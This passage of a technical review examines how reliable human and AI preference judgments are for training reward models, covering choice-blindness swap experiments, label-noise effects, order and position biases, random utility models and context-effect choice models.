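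Workers failed to point out 91% of the 200 swaps (95% interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four of theirs. One worker had picked an answer connecting the name "morning star" with the planet Venus. After the swap, the worker praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, though it described Lucifer as a planet.

This does not show that nine in ten preferences are illusory, because the swap came after the vote and nobody voted on the same pair again. Wu leaves repeat testing to future work. A person can have a stable preference between two unfamiliar paragraphs and still fail to recognise, a second later, which one is on the screen. Some workers may also have noticed the swap and not bothered to object. Several who had reported no swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

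AI models classified the workers' written explanations, with manual checks. In 34.5% of the swaps, the explanation matched the answer the worker had originally chosen, so some of the first judgment had survived. In 21%, it matched the substituted answer, as if the worker had adopted the new choice. Another 35.5% were too vague to match either answer, and in the remaining 9% the worker reported the swap. The experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust the explanations people write for their votes, but weaker reason to distrust the votes themselves. The earlier experiments with faces suggest that believing a false report of one's choice can change later choices, but raters in ordinary preference collection receive no such report.

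*PARIKSHA* (2024), a large study of evaluation in many languages, tested the stability of human judgments more directly by repeating 10% of its comparisons with the two answers in the opposite order. On average, more than 90% of human verdicts stayed the same. Many of those pairs may have had an obvious winner, so the figure could be lower for close calls, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that most votes are made up on the spot.

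### What mislabelled votes do to a reward model

In a separate experiment, Wu asked whether developers would notice if many of their labels were wrong. He took the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, reversed between 0% and 50% of them at random, and trained reward models on the results. The models had either 86 million or 2 billion parameters, far fewer than those in commercial use.

Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Reversing 10% of the labels cut the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% cut it by 4.5 points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. The smaller model's gap halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's when 33% were.

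The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this. Suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.85. If a fifth of the labels are reversed at random, A's share falls to 62% and the gap to 0.49. A still has the higher score, so accuracy doesn't reflect the change. The smaller gap matters because the next stage of training depends on the size of the gaps as well as their direction.

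To measure the effect on output, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, selected the answer each reward model scored highest, and scored those selections with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and it necessarily disappeared at 50%, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. The corrupted reward models still gave the selected answers higher scores when there were more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen what looked like progress.

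Which labels were wrong also mattered. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Errors concentrated on close calls could therefore do disproportionate harm. Wu's two experiments cannot be combined to estimate that harm. Workers missed 91% of the swaps, but the swaps did not reverse any votes, so that figure does not measure how many real labels are wrong.

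### Question order, screen position and ratings

Question-order effects appear in paid labelling work. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes a 2022 experiment by Beck and colleagues in which people labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first, but in 39.3% when it came second. This seven-point shift is similar to the one in the Clinton and Gore poll. Because people judged each tweet on its own, the experiment applies most directly to tasks where raters answer several questions about each chatbot response, such as whether it is safe and then whether it is helpful.

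Evidence that people favour an answer because of its position on the screen is much weaker. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected several human judgments on each of thousands of pairs of answers. Raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, with no overall preference in the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later answer may make a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. When raters scored the helpfulness of each answer separately, the second also did better, by a similar margin. This is consistent with the second answers being better, but position might have affected these scores too.

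In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which used a dataset with randomised positions, people showed no such tilt and preferred the second answer almost exactly 50% of the time. This counts against a position effect only if they saw the answers in the randomised order when they voted, because shuffling the answers afterwards would produce an even split whatever their biases. The repeated comparisons in *PARIKSHA* are better evidence, and they indicate that any average effect is small.

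Ratings and direct choices also disagree, though less than in the experiments with bets. Wang and colleagues' raters first scored each answer from 1 to 5 and then said which they preferred. The difference in scores correlated closely with the strength of preference (0.90). When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. This is probably because the scale is coarse, since two answers can both deserve a 3 even if one is slightly better.

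*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found cases where the ratings favoured one answer but the direct comparison did not. The gap between ratings was largest when the two methods agreed, which suggests that these contradictions occur mainly when answers are close in quality, a pattern that random error would also produce. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, by contrast, the reversals had a predictable direction, with people favouring long shots more when they named a price than when they chose between bets. Neither study of chatbot answers establishes a comparable direction, such as ratings favouring longer answers and choices favouring shorter ones.

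### Do raters change as they work?

Fatigue could plausibly make a rater's votes drift, but for preference labels this remains a hypothesis. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that long or distressing shifts could change what raters reward, and that people working under the same conditions might drift in the same direction. It proposes an audit but does not measure the effect. It also notes that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, who often see disturbing material, with less from people who rank chatbot answers. Preference datasets often include timestamps but usually leave out breaks, workload and what a rater saw earlier.

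There is some evidence that a person's labels vary from one occasion to another. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) separated the variation in a set of language labels into several sources and found evidence for each. The sources included item difficulty, lasting differences between annotators, and situational noise, which covers cases where the same person gives different answers at different times. But the labels concerned whether one sentence follows from another, and situational noise could come from distraction or a slip of the mouse as easily as from fatigue.

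### AI judges

The order in which answers appear, at least, affects AI judges more than it affects people. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, reversing the order changed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of three judges in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, chose the second answer more than 60% of the time. However, the AI judge in *PARIKSHA* was about as consistent as the people in that study.

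The form of the question matters too. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. This reversed the AI judges' preference in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the judges scored each answer separately. The result resembles Hsee's dictionary study, where seeing two options together also changed which features counted. Tripathi and colleagues did not test whether human raters of chatbot answers would show the same difference.

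Wu also tried a version of the swap on 15 AI judges, by telling each one that it had preferred the answer it had rejected. Nine of them almost always corrected the error, but their earlier reply was still in the conversation, so they could do this just by checking that reply. When Wu removed the reasons from the earlier reply, one judge, DeepSeek-R1, accepted 52% of the false reports, up from 1.5%.

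Bakshi and colleagues used AI judges to run the three-answer test that Arena votes do not allow. Eight models answered 200 Arena prompts, and four AI judges made 138,400 choices of the best answer from sets of two or three. Some sets contained one model's answer, a sibling model's answer and an outsider's. Matching sets replaced the sibling's answer with an unrelated one of similar strength. The log-odds of judges choosing the outsider's answer over the first were 0.10 higher (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16) with the sibling's answer present than in the matching sets, which means the odds were about 10% higher. This is the similarity effect, and it violates Luce's condition.

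That figure combines choices across all the prompts. When the researchers compared the odds within each prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09), and only two of the four judges showed a clear shift.

### Differences between people and prompts

Choice rates averaged over many prompts can violate Luce's condition even if the choices on each prompt satisfy it. Suppose half of the requests are for code and half are for poems, and model A beats an outsider on every coding request but loses to it on every poem. Each wins 50% overall. If a twin of A with the same strengths is added, the outsider still wins all the poems, but A and its twin split the coding requests and get 25% each. The outsider's odds against A have doubled, although nobody's preference between the two has changed on any request. The siblings in the three-answer test tended to be strong on the same prompts, so this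 effect probably explains part of the pooled result.

Differences between people can produce the Arena pattern in the same way. For example, an old chatbot and its successor might both use many bullet points while a rival uses none. Half of the voters add three points to an answer's score for bullets, and the other half subtract three. Apart from this, the old chatbot is as good as the rival, and the successor is one point better. Every voter follows the Bradley–Terry rule exactly. The old chatbot wins 50% of its votes against the rival and the successor wins 55%, so scores fitted to these votes would predict that the successor beats the old chatbot 55% of the time. It actually wins 73%, because the effect of the bullets cancels out when both answers have them.

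Pooling votes can produce a cyclic part for similar reasons, as Xing acknowledges. So neither Arena study can show that the presence of one answer changes how any individual judges another. Bakshi and colleagues tried to account for differences between prompts by sorting them into 20 topics and giving each model a separate score for each topic. The multipliers for relatives stayed above 1 and rose slightly, but prompts within a topic still vary a great deal. Bakshi and colleagues also could not separate the effect of similar answers from differences in voters' tastes.

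A reward model scores each answer using the prompt but usually not the voter's identity. A pattern that comes from combining different people's votes could therefore affect it, while one that comes from combining votes on different prompts need not.

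## Can random utility models account for these effects?

Random utility models can account for many of these effects, but not all. Much of the evidence that critics of preference learning cite against fixed utilities counts only against the Bradley–Terry model, which is one restrictive random utility model among many.

Only the order of the utilities affects what people choose, so a random utility model amounts to a probability distribution over rankings. *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) defines the model so that the chance that people choose an option from a set is the total probability of the rankings that place that option above everything else in the set.

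A random utility model can give the six possible rankings of three options any probabilities that add up to 100%, so it has five free parameters. Bradley–Terry has only two, because three scores contain just two independent differences. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the logit, which extends Bradley–Terry to larger sets, is the only random utility model that satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives. So if a third option shifts the odds between two others, the logit can't account for the shift, but other random utility models may still account for it.

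### The red bus and the blue bus

Debreu offered his example of the two recordings as an objection to Luce's condition, and economists later retold it with buses. In the version that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use, half of the population prefers red buses to blue ones. Two companies, A and B, run red buses, and half of the population prefers A's to B's. Every pair of buses splits people evenly, so Bradley–Terry gives all three the same score. It therefore predicts that when all three are available, a third of the population will choose each bus and two thirds will choose red, even though half of the population still prefers blue.

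A distribution over rankings can account for this. Suppose a quarter of the population holds each of four rankings: A, B, blue; B, A, blue; blue, A, B; and blue, B, A. Riders still split evenly between any two buses, and the blue bus keeps half of them when all three run.

The logit model fails here because it treats the random parts of the utilities as independent. Each red bus gets its own random draw, so red has two chances to have the highest utility. But someone who likes one red bus probably likes the other for the same reason.

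### Letting utilities move together

The most direct repair is to let the random parts of two utilities be correlated, which Thurstone's model allows if one drops his simplifying assumption that the correlation is zero. Write s for an option's average utility, σ for the size of the noise and ρ for the correlation between the noise in two options. Then

P(i over j) = Φ((sᵢ − sⱼ) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))))

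where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Whatever luck the two options share cancels when people compare them, so a higher correlation leaves less noise in the comparison. With an average lead of 1 and noise of size 1, the better option wins 76% of the time if the correlation is zero, 83% if it is 0.47 and 99% if it is 0.9.

Bakshi and colleagues use this formula to interpret the lopsided votes between related models on Chatbot Arena. If the noise correlation is ρ₀ between unrelated models and ρ between related ones, votes between related models should be more decisive by a factor of √((1 − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ)). The multiplier of 1.37 for versions of one model corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 if unrelated models have none. Some correlation between unrelated models is likely, because chatbots share a lot of training data. If it is 0.3, the correlation between versions of one model rises to 0.63.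 These conversions are approximate because the multipliers come from a slightly different curve.

Correlated noise has some independent support. When people in the PRISM dataset rated several answers on one screen, their ratings of answers from two versions of the same model had an adjusted correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. Xing's theory of limited attention predicts less decisive votes when two answers are hard to tell apart, but the Arena pattern for related models is the opposite.

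The nested logit, a standard tool in transport economics, reaches a similar result by sorting options into nests. Each nest has a dissimilarity parameter λ between 0 and 1. The model divides the score difference between two options in the same nest by λ, so a multiplier of 1.37 means a λ of 0.73. If λ is 1, the model reduces to Luce's rule, and adding a second red bus with equal scores cuts the blue bus's share from 50% to 33%. The share falls only to 38% if λ is 0.73, and it approaches 50% as λ approaches 0.

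Nests can contain smaller nests, with versions grouped within generations and generations within labs. The model then requires votes to become more decisive as the options become more closely related, and the 2023–24 Arena multipliers rise in that order. But a model that fits choices between two options should also predict choices among three. Bakshi and colleagues fitted nests to AI judges' choices between two answers and applied them to choices among three. The nests predicted less accurately than Luce's rule for three of the four judges. One judge's choices among a larger model, a smaller model from the same family and an unrelated model gave a λ of 1.21, which is outside the range that random utility allows.

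A mixed logit assumes that each person follows Luce's rule but that scores differ from person to person. The voters who disagreed about bullet points in the previous section followed a mixed logit with two groups. Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in 2000 that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as you like. This makes it very useful for prediction, but a good fit is little evidence of the cause, because the same votes could come from people with different tastes or from people whose moods shift.

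In 1972 Tversky proposed a more psychological model called elimination by aspects. A person picks a feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, and rejects every option that lacks it. The process repeats until one option is left. Features that all the remaining options share do not affect the choice.

Suppose people choose between buses by elimination by aspects, with weights of 8 for redness, 3 for company A's comfortable seats, 1 for company B's low fares, and 10 for blueness. Company A's red bus beats the blue one 52% of the time (11 to 10), and company B's red bus beats it 47% of the time (9 to 10). Bradley–Terry predicts from those results that A beats B 55% of the time. But A actually wins 75% of the time, because both buses are red and only seats and fares affect the choice. When all three buses are available, the blue one gets 45% of the riders, compared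 with 33% under Luce's rule. Elimination by aspects is still a random utility model, because drawing the order of all the features in advance would produce a ranking of the buses.

### How orderly people produce a cycle

Bradley–Terry cannot represent a preference cycle, but a group of people with perfectly consistent rankings can produce one. Suppose three annotators rank three answers as follows:

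| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each preference in the cycle therefore has a probability of 2/3, although no annotator has a circular preference. The math is the same as for the diner with three moods, with three people in place of the moods. Bradley–Terry's best fit to these votes gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

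Random utility still limits how strong a cycle can be. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", because all three together would make a circle. If every ranking agrees with at most two, the average over any mixture of rankings is also at most two. Therefore

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The triangle condition requires that the proportions preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A sum to at most 2. A cycle of three 66% majorities satisfies this condition, but three 70% majorities sum to 2.1, so no mixture of consistent rankings could produce them, whether the rankings come from different people or from one person in different moods.

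Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, explain that with up to five options, a mixture of rankings can reproduce the pairwise probabilities if and only if every three options meet this condition. Larger sets need further conditions. They also note that meeting the condition is different from having no cycle among the majorities. For example, if people choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, the majorities rank the options A, B, C. But the triangle sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, so no random utility model fits.

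*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies the test to patients with damage to a part of the brain involved in valuing things. Participants chose between every pair of five items, up to 15 times per pair. The patients' choices were less consistent from one occasion to the next but still fitted a mixture of transitive rankings. A rater's changes of mind are therefore not evidence against random utility.

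Language models may behave differently. Song and colleagues gave Tversky's gambles and similar sets to 20 open-weight models and found that many of the models violated transitivity substantially and systematically. These violations could matter where AI judges supply the votes, although the models were choosing between gambles rather than judging answers.

### What no random utility model allows

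*Choosing to Rank* (2018) notes that every random utility model obeys regularity. A ranking that places A above everything else in a set also places A above everything else in any subset that contains A. So A's share of choices from the full set cannot exceed its share from the subset, however the utilities vary or correlate.

The attraction effect breaks this rule, and a little algebra shows how badly. Take a target, a rival and a decoy. The rankings that put the target above the rival are those in which the target comes first, plus the one that runs decoy, target, rival. So

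P(decoy, then target, then rival) = P(target over rival) − P(target chosen from all three)

A random utility model could match the average gain of 9.2 percentage points that Huber and colleagues found only if the ranking with the decoy on top had a probability of about −9%, which is impossible. Adjusting the noise cannot fix this, and neither can differences in taste, provided that the people who saw the decoy were otherwise like those who didn't.

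Jacob Marschak and H. D. Block turned this kind of check into a general condition around 1960. For any option and any set of rivals, the choice shares imply a probability that the option beats all of those rivals and loses to everything else. The condition is that none of these probabilities is negative. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) credits Block and Marschak with proving that the condition is necessary for random utility to hold, and Jean-Claude Falmagne with proving in 1978 that it is also sufficient, meaning that some distribution over rankings fits the choices exactly whenever the condition is met.

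With three options, the condition reduces to regularity. With four, it also limits the combined effect of adding options. For example, suppose that adding cocoa to a menu of tea and coffee lowers tea's share of choices by 10 percentage points. If the menu already includes juice as well, adding cocoa can lower tea's share by at most 10 points, because some of the people who would switch from tea to cocoa may already have switched to juice.

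The compromise effect is a less clear-cut case. In the earlier example, adding a $30,000 car to a choice between a $20,000 car and a $25,000 car raises the middle car's share relative to the cheapest car's. Random utility models can reproduce this, but only if the new car takes a larger fraction of the cheapest car's buyers than of the middle car's. Buyers who switch from the cheapest car to the new one would have to rank the most expensive car first, the cheapest second and the middle one last. The models allow such rankings, but these preferences are odd for someone who is trading price against fuel economy.

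A distribution over rankings also does not represent the order of questions, or whether a person chooses between two bets or names a price for each. A modeller could treat "answer A, shown first" and "answer A, shown second" as separate options with their own utilities. That would record the order effect without explaining it, and the model could not predict choices under a layout that nobody had tested.

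### What votes on pairs cannot reveal

A developer who accepts that utilities are correlated still cannot estimate the correlations from the usual training data, which compare two options at a time. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved this for a model in which the utilities follow a normal distribution with any pattern of correlations. For any such model with three or more options, infinitely many others predict the same result for every pair. For example, if all the options have the same average utility, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are, so even unlimited pairwise votes would carry no information about them.

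Researchers can infer the correlations from choices among three options. Suppose the utilities of two red buses and a blue bus have the same average and variance, and the blue bus's utility is independent of the other two. People choose the blue bus from the three 33% of the time if the red buses' utilities are also independent of each other, 38% if their correlation is 0.5, and 45% if it is 0.9. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that three-way choices are enough to recover all the averages and correlations, up to shifts and rescalings that don't affect any choice.

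However, every pair of options has to appear in enough three-way choices, so the amount of data needed grows with the square of the number of options. A thousand answers form about half a million pairs, so in practice a developer would have to predict correlations from the features of the answers instead of estimating each one separately.

The benefit depends on how much tastes vary. In tests with simulated users, each model was given a user's ranking of four options and predicted the user's preference between two others. When the options were equally popular on average but tastes were strongly correlated, the logit did no better than chance, while the correlated model trained on three-way choices was right 79% of the time. On real data about sushi, jokes and films, the gains over the logit were small or absent. Accuracy rose from 66% to 68% for one sushi menu and did not rise for Netflix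 films. The correlated model did worse than the logit on all four real datasets when trained only on pairs, and in simulations it sometimes found correlations that did not exist.

Modeling correlations can change which options are selected even when it barely changes average accuracy. When the models were used to select the two kinds of sushi that would please the most people, the logit selected fatty tuna and tuna, which had the highest average appeal, while the correlated model selected sea urchin and tuna. Sea urchin divides opinion, but many of the people who love it don't care much for tuna, whereas a second kind of tuna mostly pleases people who already have something they like.

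Outside information about which options are similar partly overcomes this limit. Bakshi and colleagues, for example, labeled Arena models by family, but such labels do not recover the full pattern of correlations.

Anonymous votes also don't show what a disagreement means. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a pair of answers that splits the vote evenly. Voters might form two camps with firm and opposite views, they might all waver, or they might have no preference and pick only because the interface forces them to. The votes look identical in all three cases, but each case calls for a different response. A developer might personalise the answers for two camps, average out the wavering, and ask for more information if nobody has a preference.

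Asking the same person twice distinguishes raters split into two firm camps from raters who are wavering or indifferent. With two firm camps, two different raters disagree half the time, but a rater who sees the same pair again gives the same answer. If everyone wavers, people disagree with their own earlier answers as often as with anyone else's. An option to abstain then separates wavering from indifference. Saravanan and colleagues confirmed these results only on simulated data, and their method assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, given the person's stable views. If raters remember their first answer and repeat it, wavering would look like a firm view.

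### Hidden context and the Borda count

Much of this recent work follows from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which examines what a reward model learns when some of what influenced a vote is missing from its data. The paper calls this missing information hidden context, which can be the rater's identity or mood, the day of the week, or the instructions the rater received.

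They showed that if raters compare every pair equally often and the model is free to give each answer any score, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count. The Borda count is an old voting rule. In the form used here, it scores an option by its average share of the votes against each other option. This can produce strange results. Suppose 60% of raters rank a brief answer first, a detailed one second and a rambling one last. The other 40% rank the detailed answer first, the rambling one second and the brief one last.

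| Answer | Against brief | Against detailed | Against rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives the detailed answer the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer the brief one. If the developer removes the rambling answer from the data, the brief answer scores highest. The rambling answer works like a decoy, even though it did not affect how any rater judged the other two. A trained system can therefore show a context effect that none of its raters showed.

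Real datasets seldom compare every pair equally often. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) found that training in general produces the scores whose predictions are closest to the observed vote shares, with more weight on the pairs that appear more often. If most comparisons were between the brief and detailed answers, the brief one would get the higher score. So a developer's choice of which answers to compare can change which answer the system learns to give.

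According to the same paper, a good fit to the Bradley–Terry model can result from how a dataset was built. If a developer draws every winning answer from one source and every losing answer independently from another, as some makers of synthetic data do, the comparisons always satisfy the model, so the fit is not evidence about human judgment.

Votes also record which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it raises average utility by 3.2 units, but 80% of votes go against it, so training teaches the chatbot to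 leave it out.

If hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility. Otherwise the two rankings can differ, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average utilities from comparisons alone. They add that matching the average isn't always desirable, since it could let a few people with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

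They proposed a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and the reward model was trained without labels showing which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, a standard reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one 25% of the time. One version of the new model did so 32% of the time when it used average scores, but only 13% when it used the low end of each answer's range. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68% to 66%. The improvement came from penalising answers on which the two kinds of judgment conflicted. But the method treats the ranges for two answers as independent, so it cannot represent near-copies whose scores rise and fall together.

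Later work has mostly focused on collecting more information. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for three-way comparisons when raters differ in ways the data do not record. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that a single system serves a mixed population best by following the average reward across user types, but that learning this average requires information about the annotators, though even a little helps. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, put facts about the rater, such as age and education, directly into the reward model. The model can then rank different answers best for a five-year-old and a physics student who ask what a star is, and each person's votes can still follow the Bradley–Terry rule.

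## Can classical models let context change the judgment?

No random utility model can produce an attraction effect, but other models that use ordinary probability can, if they let an option's utility depend on the other available options. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have built many such models. They are the main alternatives to quantum models of judgment. To improve on them, a quantum model needs to predict something they don't, or predict the same things with fewer free parameters.

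### Utilities with extra terms

The most permissive of these models is the universal logit, which McFadden and colleagues described in 1977. It keeps the logit formula but gives every option a separate utility in every set where it appears. It can match any choice shares whatsoever, so it rules nothing out. In 1985 Richard Batsell and John Polking showed how to break such a model into layers, and Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, turned the idea into a practical method. An option's utility is

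base value + a term for each other option in the set + a term for each pair of other options + …

A modeller can stop after any layer. Stopping after the base values gives Luce's rule.

One positive term is enough to produce an attraction effect. Suppose a target and a rival both have a base value of 0, so people split evenly between them. A decoy has a base value of −3, and its presence adds 0.42 to the target's utility. With all three on offer, the shares are proportional to exp(0.42), exp(0) and exp(−3), or 1.52, 1 and 0.05. The target gets 59% of the choices, the rival 39% and the decoy 2%. The decoy has raised the target's share by nine percentage points, which is close to the average result in Huber and colleagues' experiment.

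*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the other context effects in the same way. The similarity effect comes from negative terms between nearly identical options. If each of two red buses lowers the other's utility by 0.69, the blue bus keeps half of the riders. A positive term for a pair of options can produce the compromise effect. The middle car then gains utility only when both the cheaper and the more expensive car are present.

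The difficulty is the number of terms. Seshadri and colleagues give a formula for how many free numbers each version has, which works out as follows:

| Terms included | 10 options | 20 options |
|---|---|---|
| Base values only | 9 | 19 |
| Plus single other options | 89 | 379 |
| Plus pairs of other options | 404 | 3,609 |
| All possible terms | 4,097 | 9,437,185 |

With only three options, a model that includes a term for how each option affects the appeal of each other option has five free parameters. The choice shares also contain five independent numbers (one for each of the three pairs and two for the full set), so the model fits any result perfectly. Seshadri and colleagues give an example in which A loses to B and to C 89% of the time in pairs but wins 80% of the choices when all three are available. Since the model can fit even this, fitting the attraction effect isn't enough to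 explain it. Testing the model takes at least four options, so that terms estimated from some sets can be used to predict choices from others.

The terms also can't be learned from the usual training data. Seshadri and colleagues proved that choices from sets of a single size, such as pairs, never determine them. Suppose people split evenly between every two of A, B and C. A and B might have no effect on each other, each add 1 to the other's utility, or each subtract 0.69 from it. Equal changes cancel when people compare A with B, so all three cases predict the same votes on pairs. But when all three options are available, they predict that C will get 33%, 16% or 50% of the choices, respectively. Choices from every pair and every set of three would determine the terms if there are at least four options in all.

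A separate term for each option would be of little use for chatbot answers, because almost every answer is new. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson and Benson, 2020) instead models context effects through the options' features, so what a model learns about one option can apply to another. DeepHalo does this with a neural network.

### Do the extra terms improve predictions?

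Seshadri and colleagues tested their model on a survey of 5,029 trips to work and 3,157 shopping trips around San Francisco. The data violated Luce's condition (p = 10⁻⁷). The model also predicted held-out choices better than the mixed logits they tried, which allow only for differences in taste.

But nobody assigned travellers their options at random. People who can't drive to work because they have no car may also feel differently about buses. Some of the apparent context effect could therefore come from differences between the people who had each set of options, rather than from the options changing anyone's judgment.

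Zhang and colleagues used larger datasets of 81,086 journeys in London and 275,609 hotel searches on Expedia. The table converts their results into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the option the person chose.

| Model | London journeys | Expedia hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 42.1% | 7.2% |
| Random utility model built from neural networks | 50.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepHalo | 52.6% | 8.0% |

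In London, most of the improvement over the logit came from using features such as cost and travel time more flexibly, which doesn't require context effects. Letting the options influence one another added about two points.

Modellers can also set how many layers of terms DeepHalo uses. On the San Francisco shopping trips, a version that stopped at pairs of other options fitted almost as well as one with every layer (losses of 1.5339 and 1.5331, where lower is better). If that holds elsewhere, modellers can ignore most of the nine million terms. However, these people were choosing trains and hotels with known prices and travel times, so the results are weak evidence about how people judge passages of prose.

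### Features that stand out

Context can also change which features people notice. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, assume that each person has one true ranking based on all the features, but compares two items using only the features on which those items differ most.

Suppose answer A is 2 points ahead of answer B on layout, B is 1.5 points ahead on accuracy, and accuracy counts double. If raters weigh both, B is ahead by 1 point and should win 73% of the votes. But if they consider only layout, where the gap is larger and easier to see, A is ahead by 2 points and wins 88% of the votes. Different features stand out in different pairs, so even a person with a consistent ranking can make circular choices.

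Bower and Balzano tested the model on judgments of how compact American legislative districts look. In one case, people chose district A over B every time, B over C 67% of the time, and A over C only 70% of the time. Under a Bradley–Terry model, A should beat C at least as reliably as it beats B. People compared 20 pairs directly and also ranked them within longer lists, and the two methods gave opposite orders for four of the pairs. The researchers who collected the data had suspected that people use fewer features when they see only two districts.

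Bower and Balzano fitted their model to 5,150 direct comparisons and used it to predict how people would rank longer lists. It did better than a Bradley–Terry model with the same features on six of seven test sets. On one of those six, its average rank correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.20 for Bradley–Terry. On a second dataset, in which people compared shoes, it did no better than Bradley–Terry.

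The model recovers the true ranking only if the modeller already knows the relevant features and the rule people use to select them. Bower and Balzano had 27 measurements for districts, such as geometric properties of the shape, but no comparable list exists for chatbot answers. A developer who guessed the rule wrongly could "correct" votes that were already right.

### How a preference builds up

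Decision field theory describes the process of choosing as well as its result. *Decision Field Theory* (Busemeyer and Townsend, 1993) developed it for decisions under uncertainty, and *Multialternative Decision Field Theory* (Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend, 2001) extended it to three or more options.

Imagine someone choosing a car. She thinks about one attribute at a time, and her attention jumps unpredictably between attributes such as quality and running costs. Each car has a running total. While she thinks about quality, a car's total rises or falls depending on how its quality compares with the average of the other cars. The totals fade slightly as new comparisons come in. They also affect one another through negative connections, which are stronger between similar cars. She chooses the first car whose total reaches a threshold, or the leading car if time runs out.

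The negative connections produce the attraction effect. A decoy is worse than the target on everything, so its total soon falls below zero. A negative total multiplied by a negative connection is positive, so the decoy raises the other options' totals, and it raises the target's most because the target is most like it. In one simulation, Roe and colleagues set the connections at −0.025 between similar cars and −0.001 between dissimilar ones. At those strengths, a decoy with a total of −10 adds 0.25 to the target at each step, but only 0.01 to the rival.

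The similarity effect comes mainly from shifting attention. When the buyer thinks about quality, her preference for both high-quality cars rises, so they split the choices, while she chooses an economical car when thinking about costs. In the compromise effect, the middle car is similar enough to both extremes that a rise in her preference for it lowers her preference for them. The extremes therefore tend to do well at the same moments and split the choices.

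The decoy's total has to fall before it can help the target, so the attraction effect should grow as people deliberate. The compromise effect should grow too, since it depends on the same connections. This fits the evidence Spektor and colleagues review, in which deadlines weaken both effects but leave the similarity effect in place. A list of context terms could be fitted separately at each deadline, but unlike the theory, it wouldn't predict this pattern.

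Decision field theory has been less successful at predicting ordinary choices. In *Rigorously Testing Multialternative Decision Field Theory Against Random Utility Models*, Berkowitsch, Scheibehenne and Rieskamp (2014) had students choose repeatedly among three digital cameras. The theory did no better than a logit or a probit (a version of Thurstone's model), even on sets of cameras picked so that the models' predictions differed as much as possible. Those sets contained no decoys. In a second study, with sets designed to produce context effects, the theory predicted choices better than the other two models.

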